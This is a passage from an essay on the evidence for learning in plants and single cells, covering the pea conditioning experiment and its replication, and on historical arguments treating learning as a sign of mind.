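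The month-long effect is harder for these critics to explain, because sensory adaptation rarely lasts that long. The best alternative explanation may be growth. Many plants that are often shaken or bent by the wind develop shorter, stiffer stems, and hundreds of falls might change a *Mimosa* plant's tissues in a similar way. Such a plant would have adapted to a rough environment without learning anything about drops. An experimenter could test this by dropping one group of plants and shaking another equally hard, then checking whether each group ignored only the stimulus it had received.

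### Pavlov's peas

The best-known claim that plants can learn associations comes from Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They adapted Pavlov's experiment, using pea seedlings instead of dogs, blue light instead of food and a small fan as the signal.

Each seedling grew in darkness at the bottom of a Y-shaped plastic pipe. In each training session, a fan blew from one arm of the pipe for 90 minutes. An hour after the fan started, a blue light came on for an hour, so the two overlapped for 30 minutes. For some seedlings the light was in the same arm as the fan, and for others it was in the opposite arm. The experimenters moved the fan and the light between sessions so that the seedlings couldn't find the light by always growing toward the same side. After three sessions a day for three days, the seedlings had grown to about a centimetre below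 the fork.

On the fourth day, the experimenters left 19 of the 45 seedlings in the dark without the fan. All 19 grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 received the fan without the light, in a position that predicted light in the other arm, and 17 of them grew into that arm. The proportions were similar whether the fan had signalled light on its own side (8 of 13) or on the opposite side (9 of 13).

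Training the two groups in opposite ways helped distinguish learning from a fixed response to moving air. If peas simply grew towards moving air, only the first group would have appeared to learn, and if they simply avoided it, only the second would have.

But the fan might have disrupted the seedlings' usual growth towards the last light, leaving each one equally likely to grow into either arm. In that case, 17 or more of the 26 would have matched the prediction about one time in 12. The researchers' statistical test doesn't address this possibility. It compares the seedlings that had the fan with undisturbed ones, which all grew the same way, so it shows that the fan made a difference but not that the seedlings learned.

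A second experiment provides a little more evidence. The researchers trained 83 seedlings at different points in their daily cycle, always with the fan and light in the same arm. Of the 18 seedlings trained during their daytime and tested with the fan, 11 grew towards it. Combined with the first experiment, that makes 28 out of 44. Tossing a coin 44 times would give at least that many heads about one time in 21. This is suggestive but not strong evidence for such a surprising conclusion.

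Only 20% of the seedlings trained during their night grew towards the fan. Most grew towards the last light, as did most of the undisturbed seedlings. This counts slightly against the idea that a fan always makes peas grow at random, although the test included only 15 seedlings and they were at a different point in their daily cycle. Gagliano and colleagues take the failure at night as a sign that peas learn only when it is useful to look for light. It is hard to tell whether this is right, because the undisturbed seedlings also behaved differently. In a third group, trained partly in the day and partly at night, only 46% of the undisturbed seedlings grew towards the last light, so there was no consistent habit for learning to overcome.

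The experiment had no group that received the fan and the light at unrelated times, and no group that received the light before the fan. The researchers suggested testing a light-first group in future, and wrote that if it had the same effect, the peas would be showing a kind of sensitisation. One person judged which way each seedling had grown and read out its number, while the person who had set up the test wrote down the result. This is better than having one person do both, but someone who knew the treatments still helped record the results.

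### The failed replication

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings and stricter scoring. Markel removed the fans and lights and put the plants in random order before leaving the room. Someone with no other part in the experiment then scored them. A seedling counted only if it had grown more than five millimetres into one arm and not into the other.

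The table compares trained seedlings given the fan on the final day with trained seedlings given nothing. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the fan had no effect.

| Position of fan and light in training | Seedlings with fan / without fan, Gagliano and colleagues | *p* | Seedlings with fan / without fan, Markel | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same arm | 13 / 10 | 0.0027 | 61 / 60 | 0.335 |
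| Opposite arms | 13 / 9 | 0.0017 | 42 / 40 | 0.387 |

Markel's undisturbed seedlings had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been, whereas all the undisturbed seedlings in the original study had done so. This makes the replication less decisive than its size suggests. If plants already grow in nearly random directions, a fan can't make them much more random, and an effect of learning is harder to see. Markel included extra groups to check whether a fan disturbs growth towards the light and found no significant effect, but there was little such growth to disturb.

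The replication also excluded 197 of its 480 seedlings, mostly because they had grown too quickly or too slowly. Markel used a different variety of pea because the original was not available. The fans turned at 10,000 revolutions a minute, compared with 5,000 in the first experiment, although Markel described the fan intensity as identical.

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) welcomed the attempt but called Markel's protocol unsuitable for testing associative learning. In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, Markel (2020) compared the two set-ups and argued that the differences could not explain the failure.

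In *Associative learning in plants*, Cvrčková and Konrádová suggest that the light the seedlings grew under before training may have affected the results. Gagliano's team used white fluorescent lamps, whereas Markel used a mixture of red and blue LEDs. The suggestion is plausible because light affects how seedlings grow and how strongly they turn. The difference in lighting could explain why Markel's plants didn't grow towards the last light, but it doesn't show that Gagliano's plants had learned. To show that, someone would need to raise peas under both kinds of light and run the whole experiment, with an unpaired group, on each.

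MINT Lab's *A case study of learning in plants* describes another attempt to repeat the pea experiment, in which Aditya Ponkshe, Paco Calvo and their co-authors identified 11 practical problems, from the way seeds germinate to the design of the apparatus. For example, the pipes are opaque, so nobody can watch how a seedling reaches its final position. A seedling might start towards one arm, touch the wall and end up in the other. A transparent maze filmed in light that peas don't respond to would be a considerable improvement.

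Calvo is sympathetic to the idea of plant intelligence, so the problems his group found don't merely reflect scepticism about it. If the apparatus is unreliable, neither Gagliano's positive result nor Markel's negative one is strong evidence about whether peas can learn.

The earlier evidence is no better. *Debunking a myth* reports that Adelman's 2018 review of experiments on associative learning in plants found that most dated from the 1960s. Results were mixed, and nobody had replicated any of the positive ones. Markel adds that the older experiments with positive results lacked the controls to rule out other explanations.

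### Strawberries, tomatoes and cycles of light

Vít Latzel and Zuzana Münzbergová studied wild strawberries in *Anticipatory behavior of the clonal plant Fragaria vesca* (2018). Strawberry runners can root in several places, so researchers can see where a plant directs its growth. Latzel and Münzbergová trained some plants with nutrients in shaded soil and others with nutrients in brightly lit soil. They then gave the plants a choice between light and shade without the nutrients.

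They concluded that the plants had come to associate nutrients with a level of light. But the training affected only some measures of growth, and a plant can show "anticipation" in many ways, such as producing more runners, more rooted offspring or heavier leaves. If any of these counts as success, a positive result is more likely by chance. Researchers replicating the experiment should choose in advance which measure matters.

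Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, looked for learning in gene activity. They exposed tomato plants to five minutes of ultrasound, then immediately watered them with a solution that imitates drought. Five days later, they gave the plants either ultrasound or drought alone, and after another two days they measured the activity of four genes, two that normally respond to drought and two that normally respond to ultrasound.

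In plants that had received both stimuli, ultrasound alone changed the activity of the two drought genes in the way that drought does. Drought alone increased the activity of both ultrasound genes, although one of them should have become less active. The researchers describe this as evidence of association in three of the four genes, but they detected none when they waited ten days before giving the second stimulus.

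During training, the ultrasound was always over before the drought began, so it could have served as a signal for drought, but not the reverse. In a reversed-order control, a positive result like the one for the ultrasound gene would suggest that something other than prediction is at work. One stressful treatment may have changed how the plant reacted to the next.

In testing for association, Farkas and colleagues also report no comparison with plants that received ultrasound and drought on separate days. They based their conclusion partly on finding no significant difference between the responses to the two stimuli, but they had only three biological samples for each condition. With so few samples, even quite different responses may not differ significantly. The experiment shows that earlier stress affects later gene activity, but it isn't good evidence that the tomatoes learned that one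 stimulus predicts another.

The paper cites an earlier experiment by Bhandawat and co-authors, who paired music with heat in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in genetics laboratories. Sound alone then increased the activity of genes that respond to heat. The paper also discusses the dispute over the pea experiment but cites no successful repetition of it. It nonetheless counts its own result as confirmation of the earlier ones, though an experiment on tomato genes can't replicate one on the direction in which peas grow. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* is also favourable, and treats the pea experiment as having demonstrated association.

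Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, tested whether sensitive plants can count periods of light. They kept a group of the plants on a repeating schedule of two days with 12 hours of light, followed by one day of darkness. At first, the plants moved more in the early hours before a dark day than before a day with light. After about 15 days, they moved more before a day with light.

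To test whether the plants were following a 72-hour rhythm, the researchers shortened each "day" to 20 hours, and later varied its length at random. They report that the pattern continued with 20-hour days, and conclude that the plants may have kept track of the *number* of light periods.

The support for this is weaker than it sounds. In the 20-hour stage, the difference before the lights came on was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. In the random stage, it appeared only for days of 12 to 24 hours, a range the researchers chose after seeing the results. With shorter or longer days, the difference was reversed.

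The study also had no comparison group on another schedule. The plants had just had two days of light before each dark day, but less before the other days. Vishton and Bartosh doubt that fatigue or stimulation explains the results, because the pattern developed slowly. However, the plants were also getting older, and an older plant might react differently to two days of light.

The camera recorded the combined movement of all the plants, so the 23 cycles analysed in the first stage are repeated measurements of one group. The researchers acknowledge that a few plants, or even one, could have produced the pattern, and they ask for replications with more controls. The result is a good reason to run a better experiment, but not yet a good reason to believe that plants can count.

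### Habituation in slime moulds and ciliates

The evidence from single cells has a longer history. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* describes a dispute in the early twentieth century between Jennings and the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Loeb explained the movements of simple organisms as tropisms, an idea he took from plants. A tropism is a reaction to a force, such as light, that affects one side of the organism more than the other. Jennings thought that single cells had simpler versions of the mechanisms found in animals, and that their past could affect what they did.

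One of Jennings's examples was *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that attaches to a surface and draws in food with tiny hairs. When he squirted an irritating powder at it, it seemed to try several responses in turn. A 1967 attempt to repeat this failed, but it used a different species of *Stentor* that swims away more readily. Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena went back to the original species in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019), using plastic beads as the irritant.

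They found that the cell could bend away, reverse the beating of its hairs, contract, or detach and swim off. Individual cells varied a good deal, but they tended to bend or reverse the beating of their hairs before contracting, and to contract before detaching. This order makes sense because a cell that swims away has to find a new place.

*Stentor*'s behaviour is adaptively variable, but it isn't clearly learning. A person who can't open a jar may try gripping it harder, then running it under hot water, then asking for help, and might go through the same steps with the next jar. To show that *Stentor* had learned, an experimenter would have to let it settle again, squirt it again and find that it moved more quickly to the response that had worked.

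The evidence that *Stentor* habituates is better. David Wood showed in the 1970s that it contracts less often in response to repeated taps, and that the change is specific to the stimulus. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that more recent experiments combining measurements with mathematical models found that the cells switch between distinct states as they learn to ignore a tap. A gradual decline in a group's contractions can therefore hide sudden changes in individual cells.

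The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can grow large enough to see. Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour tested it in *Habituation in non-neural organisms* (2016). They placed each slime mould at one end of an agar jelly bridge, with food at the other end. Some bridges contained quinine or caffeine, which slime moulds avoid. At first, the slime moulds were reluctant to cross these bridges, but became less so as the experimenters repeated the test daily.

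*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on *Physarum*, reports that slime moulds that had become used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those used to caffeine still avoided quinine. So they weren't too tired to react and hadn't lost their sensitivity to chemicals in general. They might still have become less sensitive to quinine in particular, as the baker does to bread.

*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* has since reported the same effect, with slime moulds becoming used to quinine after four days of training. Habituation in *Physarum* is therefore better supported than any claim about associative learning in plants.

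How to describe the change remains uncertain. The same paper cites experiments showing that slime moulds take in and retain the chemical during training, and that this is closely involved in habituation. A sceptic could compare this with a regular coffee drinker whom caffeine no longer keeps awake, which we would usually call tolerance. A slime mould that crosses the bridge because it already contains quinine may be tolerant in the same way.

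But the retained chemical may not be the whole explanation. During training, the slime mould's network of fluid-carrying tubes changed from a branching pattern to a mesh. Interfering with the network after training affected the behaviour, which would be surprising if only the amount of quinine mattered. Vogel and Dussutour also found that a habituated slime mould can pass on the change by fusing with another. The shared fluid might contain quinine, some other chemical or both, so this finding fits either explanation.

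Tolerance and habituation may not be mutually exclusive. If retained quinine changes how the slime mould next responds to quinine, it serves as a record of past exposure. Most of the definitions in the previous section don't require a memory to be complicated, though many people would hesitate to call retained quinine a memory because it seems too simple.

### How a cell could habituate

A cell can habituate with only a few kinds of molecule. Suppose a tap activates a receptor on a cell's surface, which starts a chemical signal inside. The signal makes the cell contract, but also makes it produce an inhibitor that weakens later signals. The signal disappears within seconds, but the cell takes much longer to break down the inhibitor, so some is still there when the next tap comes. That tap produces a weaker contraction and adds more inhibitor.

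A simple calculation shows how this leads to habituation. Let *I* be the amount of inhibitor present when a tap arrives, and let the strength of the response be

*R* = 1 / (1 + *I*).

Each tap adds one unit of inhibitor, and a fraction *f* of the total remains when the next tap arrives. The amount at the next tap is therefore

*I*(next) = *f* × (*I* + 1).

Suppose 80% of the inhibitor remains from one tap to the next, so *f* = 0.8. There is no inhibitor at the first tap, and the response is 1. At the second there are 0.8 units, and the response falls to 0.56. It then falls to 0.41 and 0.34, and eventually levels off at 0.2, when the cell breaks down as much inhibitor between taps as each tap adds.

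If the taps stop for ten of these intervals, most of the inhibitor disappears and the next response recovers to 0.65. If the taps come half as often, more inhibitor disappears between them, and the response levels off at 0.36 instead of 0.2. Animals also recover from habituation with rest, and habituate more strongly when stimuli come close together.

The model can also explain why the change is specific to one stimulus. If the inhibitor blocks a step that only the tap's signal uses, the cell will respond normally to light. For dishabituation, a second stimulus would have to remove or counteract the inhibitor.

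Lina Eckert, Gunawardena and colleagues examined more realistic models in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* (2024). Researchers recognise ten characteristics of habituation, seven of which involve a single stimulus. In their models, small networks of molecules could reproduce all seven. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* proposes a model for *Physarum*, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits that would habituate. These models show that a cell could habituate in this way, but not that *Stentor* or *Physarum* does.

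Single cells also complicate the definition of habituation. The definition excludes sensory adaptation, which is easy to tell apart from habituation when an animal's eyes and brain are separate. In a single cell, the inhibitor might act on the receptor itself or one step later. The first would be sensory adaptation and the second habituation, even though both cells might behave identically. For single cells, it may be more useful to ask how specific the change is and how long it lasts than to insist on the distinction.

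### Can single cells learn associations?

Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued for reopening older claims of conditioning in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021). They paid particular attention to Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who worked with *Paramecium* in the 1950s. Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats, into a dish of the cells. When she later lowered a clean wire, more trained cells than untrained cells gathered on it.

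Donald Jensen objected that bacteria from the wire had probably remained in the water, so the cells might have gathered where there was food without having learned anything about the wire. The objection was reasonable, but Gershman and colleagues argue that other scientists accepted it too readily and that it doesn't explain all of Gelber's results. They don't claim that her experiments settle the question. A modern replication could film individual cells, measure the bacteria in the water and include a group that received the wire and the food at separate times.

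In 1979, Todd Hennessey and co-authors reported that *Paramecium* could learn to respond to a vibration paired with an electric shock. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* mentions an experiment in which shocks trained *Paramecium* to distinguish light from dark. It also describes how *Tetrahymena*, a related cell, swims in circles inside a tiny droplet and keeps doing so after its release into a larger space. Like the swaying a person may feel after getting off a boat, this shows that confinement has a lasting effect, but not that the cell has learned to connect two events.

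In 2019, Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues claimed to have conditioned amoebae. Amoebae usually move towards the negative side of an electric field. The researchers put a chemical that attracts amoebae on the positive side, and afterwards many of them moved that way in the field without the chemical. This is a more direct test of association than most of the work on plants, and replications by more laboratories would be valuable.

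People generally remember more when they spread their studying over several sessions than when they do it all at once. In *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (2024), Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues looked for a similar effect in two lines of cultured human cells, one of them originally from a kidney. They didn't test for association, although news reports often described their experiment as showing that cells outside the brain can learn.

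The researchers gave the cells a gene that produces a glowing protein when CREB, a molecule involved in forming memories in the brain, is active. They then stimulated the cells with chemicals that activate the relevant pathways. Four short pulses with gaps between them made the cells glow more strongly, and for longer, than a single long pulse. When the researchers blocked CREB or ERK, another molecule in the pathway, the advantage of spaced pulses disappeared.

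The experiment shows that cells without synapses can respond differently to the same chemical depending on its timing, and keep a trace of the difference. But the researchers measured the glow that followed the pulses, not how the cells responded to a later signal. Lövdén and colleagues require a learner to react differently when it meets the same information again, so by their standard the cells have shown part of what learning requires. The cells also gained nothing from glowing, so unlike the knotweed, they have a kind of memory with no useful behaviour.

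### Plasticity, habituation and association

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that plants and single cells show adaptive plasticity. Peas turn towards light, and *Stentor* leaves a place where something keeps irritating it. Such behaviour counts as intelligent under Stenhouse's definition, but an organism could do all of this without its past changing how it later responds to the same thing.

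Habituation is well supported in *Physarum* and *Stentor*. In *Physarum*, the effect is specific to one chemical and has appeared in more than one study. Its mechanism is uncertain, but that is no reason to deny that it occurs. Habituation is also likely in *Mimosa*, where the response to being dropped declines reliably and the change can last for weeks. The evidence for *Mimosa* would be stronger if researchers showed that a different stimulus restores the response and ruled out lasting changes in growth.

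Associative learning has not been established in any plant. The best-known evidence is the pea experiment, but a larger replication did not reproduce its result, and the work on tomatoes does not fix its main weaknesses. The replication had problems of its own, so it does not rule out associative learning in plants. The evidence for single cells is somewhat more promising, because several experiments on different species have had similar results and cells are easier to test in large numbers. But it still depends heavily on old studies and on results that need independent confirmation.

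A convincing experiment with peas would begin by finding conditions in which untrained seedlings reliably grow towards the last light. It would then compare seedlings that received the fan before the light with others that received the light first, or received the two at unrelated times. If only the first group followed the fan, and a second laboratory got the same result, that would be good evidence that peas can learn an association.

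## Why was learning taken as a sign of mind?

Even if another laboratory showed that peas can learn an association, it would still be unclear whether peas feel anything. Psychologists in the late nineteenth century faced the same problem with animals, and several settled on learning as the best sign of a mind, by which they usually meant consciousness.

### Purposeful movements without a mind

Nobody can observe another creature's thoughts or feelings directly. George Romanes (1882), in *Animal Intelligence*, wrote that we know them only through the creature's actions, which he called "ambassadors". A woman who burns her hand cries out because it hurts. When her neighbour burns his hand and cries out, she infers that it hurts him too. Romanes thought we have to reason about animals in the same way.

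Romanes was a friend of Darwin, and the theory of evolution made this reasoning seem more plausible. Rasmussen explains in *Invertebrate Psychology before and after Darwin* that shared ancestry became central to comparisons between human and animal minds after 1859. The theory also gave Romanes a motive, because he and Darwin wanted to show that evolution could have bridged the mental gulf between people and animals. Margaret Floy Washburn points out in her comparative psychology textbook, *The Animal Mind* (1908), that opponents of evolution appealed to the size of this gulf.

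Romanes did not think that every movement was evidence of a mind. He excluded the flow of a river because a river is too unlike a living body and does the same thing whenever the circumstances are the same. An animal that seems to choose what to do is a better candidate, but he didn't think apparent choice was enough to show a mind. If a man has a broken back that cuts the nerves between his brain and his legs, his foot still pulls away when somebody tickles it, though he doesn't feel the tickling or know that his foot has moved. The spinal cord can produce a useful movement by itself, so an animal's useful movements might also be reflexes that it does not feel.

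Romanes therefore proposed a stricter test. He asked whether the organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" because of what has happened to it. He compared a reflex to a machine that makes the same movement whenever somebody touches the same spring. An animal inherits this machinery, and he argued that heredity could not have provided in advance for changes to it during the animal's lifetime.

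A hungry dog that eats a piece of meat might be acting by reflex. But Romanes thought that if its owner teaches it to wait for a spoken signal, we have the same kind of evidence for the dog's mind as for a man's. His test is close to Stenhouse's later definition of intelligence, except that Romanes required the change in behaviour to come from the individual's own past and used the test to infer consciousness.

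He allowed that an animal that fails the test because it never learns might still have the beginnings of feeling, which its behaviour would not reveal. He also admitted that passing the test was not strict proof of mind, because the behaviour might still involve something non-mental.

This second admission is a bigger problem for his argument than he allowed. Heredity can't have settled in advance which word a particular dog will wait for, but it can supply a mechanism that changes with use. The immune system is one, and a cell that habituates by building up an inhibitor would be another. The cell's response would change because of its past, but through inherited chemistry. Romanes's argument shows that a learned response is not a fixed reflex. To conclude that it is conscious, he also has to assume that unconscious machinery cannot change itself.

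### Animals that fail to learn

Jacques Loeb, the physiologist who explained the movements of simple organisms as tropisms, used a similar test but drew a stronger conclusion. His book *Comparative Physiology of the Brain and Comparative Psychology* (1900) made "associative memory" the mark of consciousness. He meant the mechanism by which a stimulus comes to have the effects of other stimuli that once acted at about the same time, as in classical conditioning. Loeb held that any animal we can train has associative memory, and therefore a mind.

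Unlike Romanes, Loeb wrote as if animals that can't learn have no consciousness. He was pleased that this view put an end to the idea that all matter is conscious. Washburn thinks he was relying on the principle that scientists should not make unnecessary assumptions. That principle is a good reason not to assert that a jellyfish is conscious, but a weaker reason to assert that it isn't. She also reports the physiologist W. A. Nagel's objection that Loeb gave no evidence for treating associative memory as the criterion of consciousness.

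Another physiologist, Albrecht Bethe, tried to apply the test by giving a crab at least five chances to learn to avoid a dangerous object. When it failed, he concluded that crabs have no mental processes. He reached the same conclusion about ants and bees. The psychologist Robert Yerkes replied in *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (1905) that a crab that fails after five trials might succeed after ten, and asked who should decide how many chances the animal gets. By then, other researchers had shown that Bethe was wrong about what these animals can learn.

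Yerkes doubted that there was any animal that couldn't learn. He suggested that a crayfish might need a hundred or more trials to learn something that a frog learns in 20, a dog in five and a person in one. These were rough figures to illustrate a point, but he also had evidence from single cells. Jennings had found that a stimulus can leave a trace in *Stentor*, so that the cell later reacts differently to the same stimulus, and he regarded this as the basis of memory. In a passage that Yerkes quotes, Jennings describes *Stentor*'s series of reactions as trial and error turning into intelligence, although "the intelligence lasts for only very short periods". (Modern experiments support habituation in *Stentor* better than they support this.)

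If every organism can learn, learning cannot separate conscious organisms from unconscious ones. Yerkes recognised this, writing that the ability to learn was worthless as a test by itself unless all living matter is conscious, in which case nobody needs a test. But later in the same article he says that all animals can learn, and that this indicates a low grade of consciousness. He seems to have adopted the assumption that he said would make his criteria unnecessary. He might answer that his criteria can still show what kind of consciousness an animal has, but Loeb was trying to answer a different question.

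Jennings was more cautious about consciousness than about learning. In the preface to his next book, *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), he says that observation and experiment can't deal directly with consciousness. *The mental life of plants and worms* (2014) recounts that he kept mental language out of his descriptions of single cells but ended the book with a chapter on behaviour and mind. There he wrote that if *Amoeba* were a large animal that people met every day, they would at once credit it with states such as pleasure.

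He was probably right that people would respond to a huge *Amoeba* as if it had feelings. We may deny it feelings only because it is small, which would be a poor reason, but we may also credit large animals with feelings too easily. People get angry with cars that won't start, so such a response is not much evidence that *Amoeba* has feelings.

### Variable behaviour and fast learning

Washburn considered the possible signs of mind, starting with the simplest. She argued that responding to a stimulus isn't enough, since a ball bounces when it hits the floor. Using stored energy, as an animal does and a ball doesn't when it moves away from an obstacle, isn't enough either, because gunpowder also releases far more energy than the match that lights it. Nor is choosing between stimuli, since chlorine in a mixture of hydrochloric acid and silver nitrate combines with the silver and leaves the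 rest. She thought the usefulness of behaviour added nothing to the case for a mind, because useful behaviour consists largely of accepting some stimuli and avoiding others.

Variable behaviour seems more promising because many unconscious processes in the human body, such as digestion, are fairly uniform, and actions we repeat often tend to become both more uniform and less conscious. But Washburn noticed that people also vary for reasons unrelated to what they are thinking. We remember names easily on some days and can't find the right word on others, often because of some bodily condition we aren't aware of. Even if an animal were only a complicated machine, we should expect it to behave irregularly. She concluded that behaviour can be evidence of mind only if it varies *because of the individual's past*.

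She thought even this was too generous if the change is slow. The wood of a violin responds differently to the strings after ten years of playing. A blacksmith's apprentice learns what to do in one or two lessons, but his muscles take much longer to become strong enough to do it well. Only the first change involves consciousness. If an animal needs hundreds of trials before it responds differently, something in its tissues may have changed as a muscle does.

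Washburn's example of fast learning is a man who has to work a combination lock to get out of a room. After a long search he finds the combination. The next time somebody locks him in, he opens the lock at once. His muscles can't have changed so quickly, so she thought he must have consciously remembered what he did before.

She did not think this settled the matter for animals. A single very harmful or very rewarding event might change what an animal does without the animal calling anything to mind. Speed of learning is also a doubtful sign of mind because even photographic film can store information after a single exposure, though she doesn't mention this.

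Slow learning isn't good evidence against consciousness. In a study reprinted in *Animal Intelligence* (1911), Thorndike shut hungry cats and dogs in boxes and watched them learn to work the catches and reach food outside. According to Washburn, cats and dogs learn such things too slowly for us to infer that they remember the solution as an idea. But she thought it improbable that they lacked consciousness altogether, because their nervous systems are so similar to ours.

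Yerkes also wanted to combine behaviour with anatomy. He listed six criteria, roughly in order of increasing importance, and applied them to a sea anemone.

| Criterion | What Yerkes concluded about the sea anemone |
|---|---|
| General form of the body | Too different from ours to be evidence of consciousness, though the difference is not evidence against it |
| Nervous system | Not similar enough to that of animals we know to be conscious |
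| Specialised parts of the nervous system | Enough for bare sentience at most |
| Discrimination | Present. It reacts differently to different kinds and strengths of stimulus |
| Modifiability | Nobody had studied it carefully, but he expected that the animal could learn |
| Variability of reaction | None so far. Its reactions seemed uniform |

He concluded that the anemone is probably conscious of differences between stimuli but shows no sign of intelligence or reason. Most entries in the table are doubtful or negative, so this conclusion depends heavily on discrimination. Washburn's example of silver and chlorine suggests that discrimination can't support it. Using several criteria is sensible if each provides some evidence, but combining six doesn't help if all of them would be just as likely to be met by an unconscious animal.

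### How much mind to infer

Even if we accept that an animal has a mind, we still have to decide how much thought to attribute to it, and Romanes was not always strict about this. He collected many stories from correspondents, and accepted one from an Australian woman who said that ants near Sydney had carried their dead in procession, two by two, and buried each in its own grave. When six or seven ants ran off without digging, the others supposedly killed them and put them all in one grave. Romanes wrote that there could hardly have been a mistake, but Washburn thought a mistake was just possible.

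C. Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist who also accepted learning as evidence of mind, showed how such stories can arise. He watched his fox terrier try to pull a crooked stick through a fence. The dog kept tugging at different places until it seized the crook and broke it off. A passer-by who had watched for only two minutes, and had missed the earlier failures, called the dog clever for knowing where the stick had caught.

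Morgan's answer was a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Washburn gives the example of a dog that cowers when its owner catches it stealing. The dog might feel remorse, it might imagine the punishment to come, or it might just feel uneasy because of past punishments, without knowing why. Under the canon, we should choose the last explanation if it accounts for everything the dog does.

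Washburn notes that the simplest explanation is not always true, but she defends the canon as a correction for people's known tendency to see their own thoughts in animals. She compares the rule to leaning to one side of a boat because somebody is pulling down the other. This is a good defence, but it only works while the bias runs in that direction. A researcher already inclined to treat animals as machines may need the opposite rule.

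Morgan's canon also can't be used to determine whether an animal is conscious. All three explanations of the cowering dog assume that it feels something, and the canon only ranks them. Someone could extend it to always prefer explanations without consciousness, but it would be hard to know where to stop. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède imagined a physiologist from Saturn who explained everything people do as tropisms. To this visitor, a young man drawn to medicine would be no different from a beetle drawn to the smell of a dead animal. The visitor would have a simple theory of human behaviour but would be wrong to conclude that people feel nothing.

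### The argument from analogy

Behind all these criteria is the same argument. In people, learning goes with consciousness. This animal learns, so it is probably conscious too.

Romanes gave too little support for the first step. His story about the man with the broken back shows that a reflex can occur without consciousness, but he gives no evidence that people can't learn without it. He also doesn't say whether the man's legs could learn anything. If they could, his own example would count against him. Washburn's example of the combination lock comes closer to supplying the missing evidence, but it is a single case and a favourable one, because the man in the room was searching for the combination deliberately. To support a general rule, we would also have to look at what people learn without trying or noticing.

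The argument requires only that learning be more common in conscious animals than in unconscious ones. Suppose we think a crab is as likely to be conscious as not, and that 90% of conscious animals can learn a certain task but only 30% of unconscious ones can. If the crab learns the task, it is then three times as likely to be conscious as not, a probability of 75%. But if every animal can learn the task, as Yerkes suspected of learning in general, the probability stays at 50% when the crab learns it.

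Nobody can work out the real percentages, because to measure how often unconscious animals learn, we would need animals we already knew were unconscious. Romanes and Loeb were looking for a way to recognise such animals.

It is also hard to decide how much an animal has to resemble us. Romanes accepted that the analogy is weaker for ants than for dogs, but he kept using it because he thought it was the only one available. He argued that if an ant seems to show rage, we must either conclude that it feels something like rage or refuse to think about the subject. But we can think about the subject and remain undecided, as a doctor may when a patient's symptoms fit several illnesses.

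Romanes compared his position to that of theologians who say that if there is a divine mind, the human mind is our best guide to what it is like. This comparison weakens his case because it is conditional. It supports using human feelings as a model of an ant's feelings once we know that the ant has feelings, but it does not support the claim that the ant has them.

Even as a model, the human case may mislead us. Washburn pointed out that much of what we feel when angry is a pounding heart, tense muscles and altered breathing. A wasp has no lungs, and its blood circulates differently, so we have little idea what its anger would be like. She thought that *Amoeba*, if it is conscious at all, could have no more than three or four kinds of sensation, compared with several thousand in a person. Her reason was that it reacts in the same way to almost every strong stimulus except food.

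Romanes and Washburn both replied to sceptics that anyone who refuses to infer minds from behaviour in animals must also refuse to do so in other people, whose minds we can't observe either. But the analogy with ourselves is much stronger for other people, because they have the same kind of brain and can describe what they feel. Similarly, if a drug has cured one person, we have much better reason to expect it to help another person with the same illness than to help a fish. Someone can therefore consistently accept the inference for people and dogs but doubt it for crabs.

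However, such a person can't say exactly where the doubt should begin. In the 1917 edition of her textbook, which *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* (2023) reprints in part, Washburn concluded that no particular degree of resemblance to us or speed of learning separates animals with minds from animals without them. She was confident that animals have minds if they resemble us in structure and learn rapidly. Beyond that, she thought consciousness might, "for all we know", continue in simpler and simpler forms down to the lowest living things.

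### Learning without the inference to mind

The physiologists Bethe, Theodor Beer and Jakob von Uexküll had already tried to keep the distinction between learned and fixed behaviour without reference to the mind. They proposed replacing words such as "memory" and "smell" with new terms. In animals with a nervous system, they would call a fixed response a "reflex" and a modifiable one an "antiklisis". They would call the effect of one stimulus on later ones its "resonance". Romanes had used the same distinction to tell mindless behaviour from mental behaviour, but their terms implied nothing about feeling.

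The idea behind the new words caught on, although the words themselves did not. John B. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, called the terminology absurd and argued that psychologists could manage with "stimulus", "response" and "habit". He admitted that when he began studying animals, he had been impressed by the argument that habit formation is a sign of consciousness. He now thought the search for such signs was hopeless and that psychology should give it up.

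His main reason was that the answer made no difference to his work. A researcher could assume that consciousness is present or absent anywhere in the animal kingdom "without affecting the problems of behavior by one jot or one tittle". By contrast, a researcher had to do an experiment to find out whether a rat learns a problem faster if it works on it five times a day instead of once, and the result would be the same whatever the researcher believed about the rat's feelings.

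Watson studied wild birds in the Tortugas, a group of islands off Florida. To find out which of their habits were inherited, he raised young birds himself and recorded when each response appeared. He studied the difference between inherited and learned behaviour for its own sake, whereas Romanes had wanted to separate the two because he thought that learning revealed a mind.

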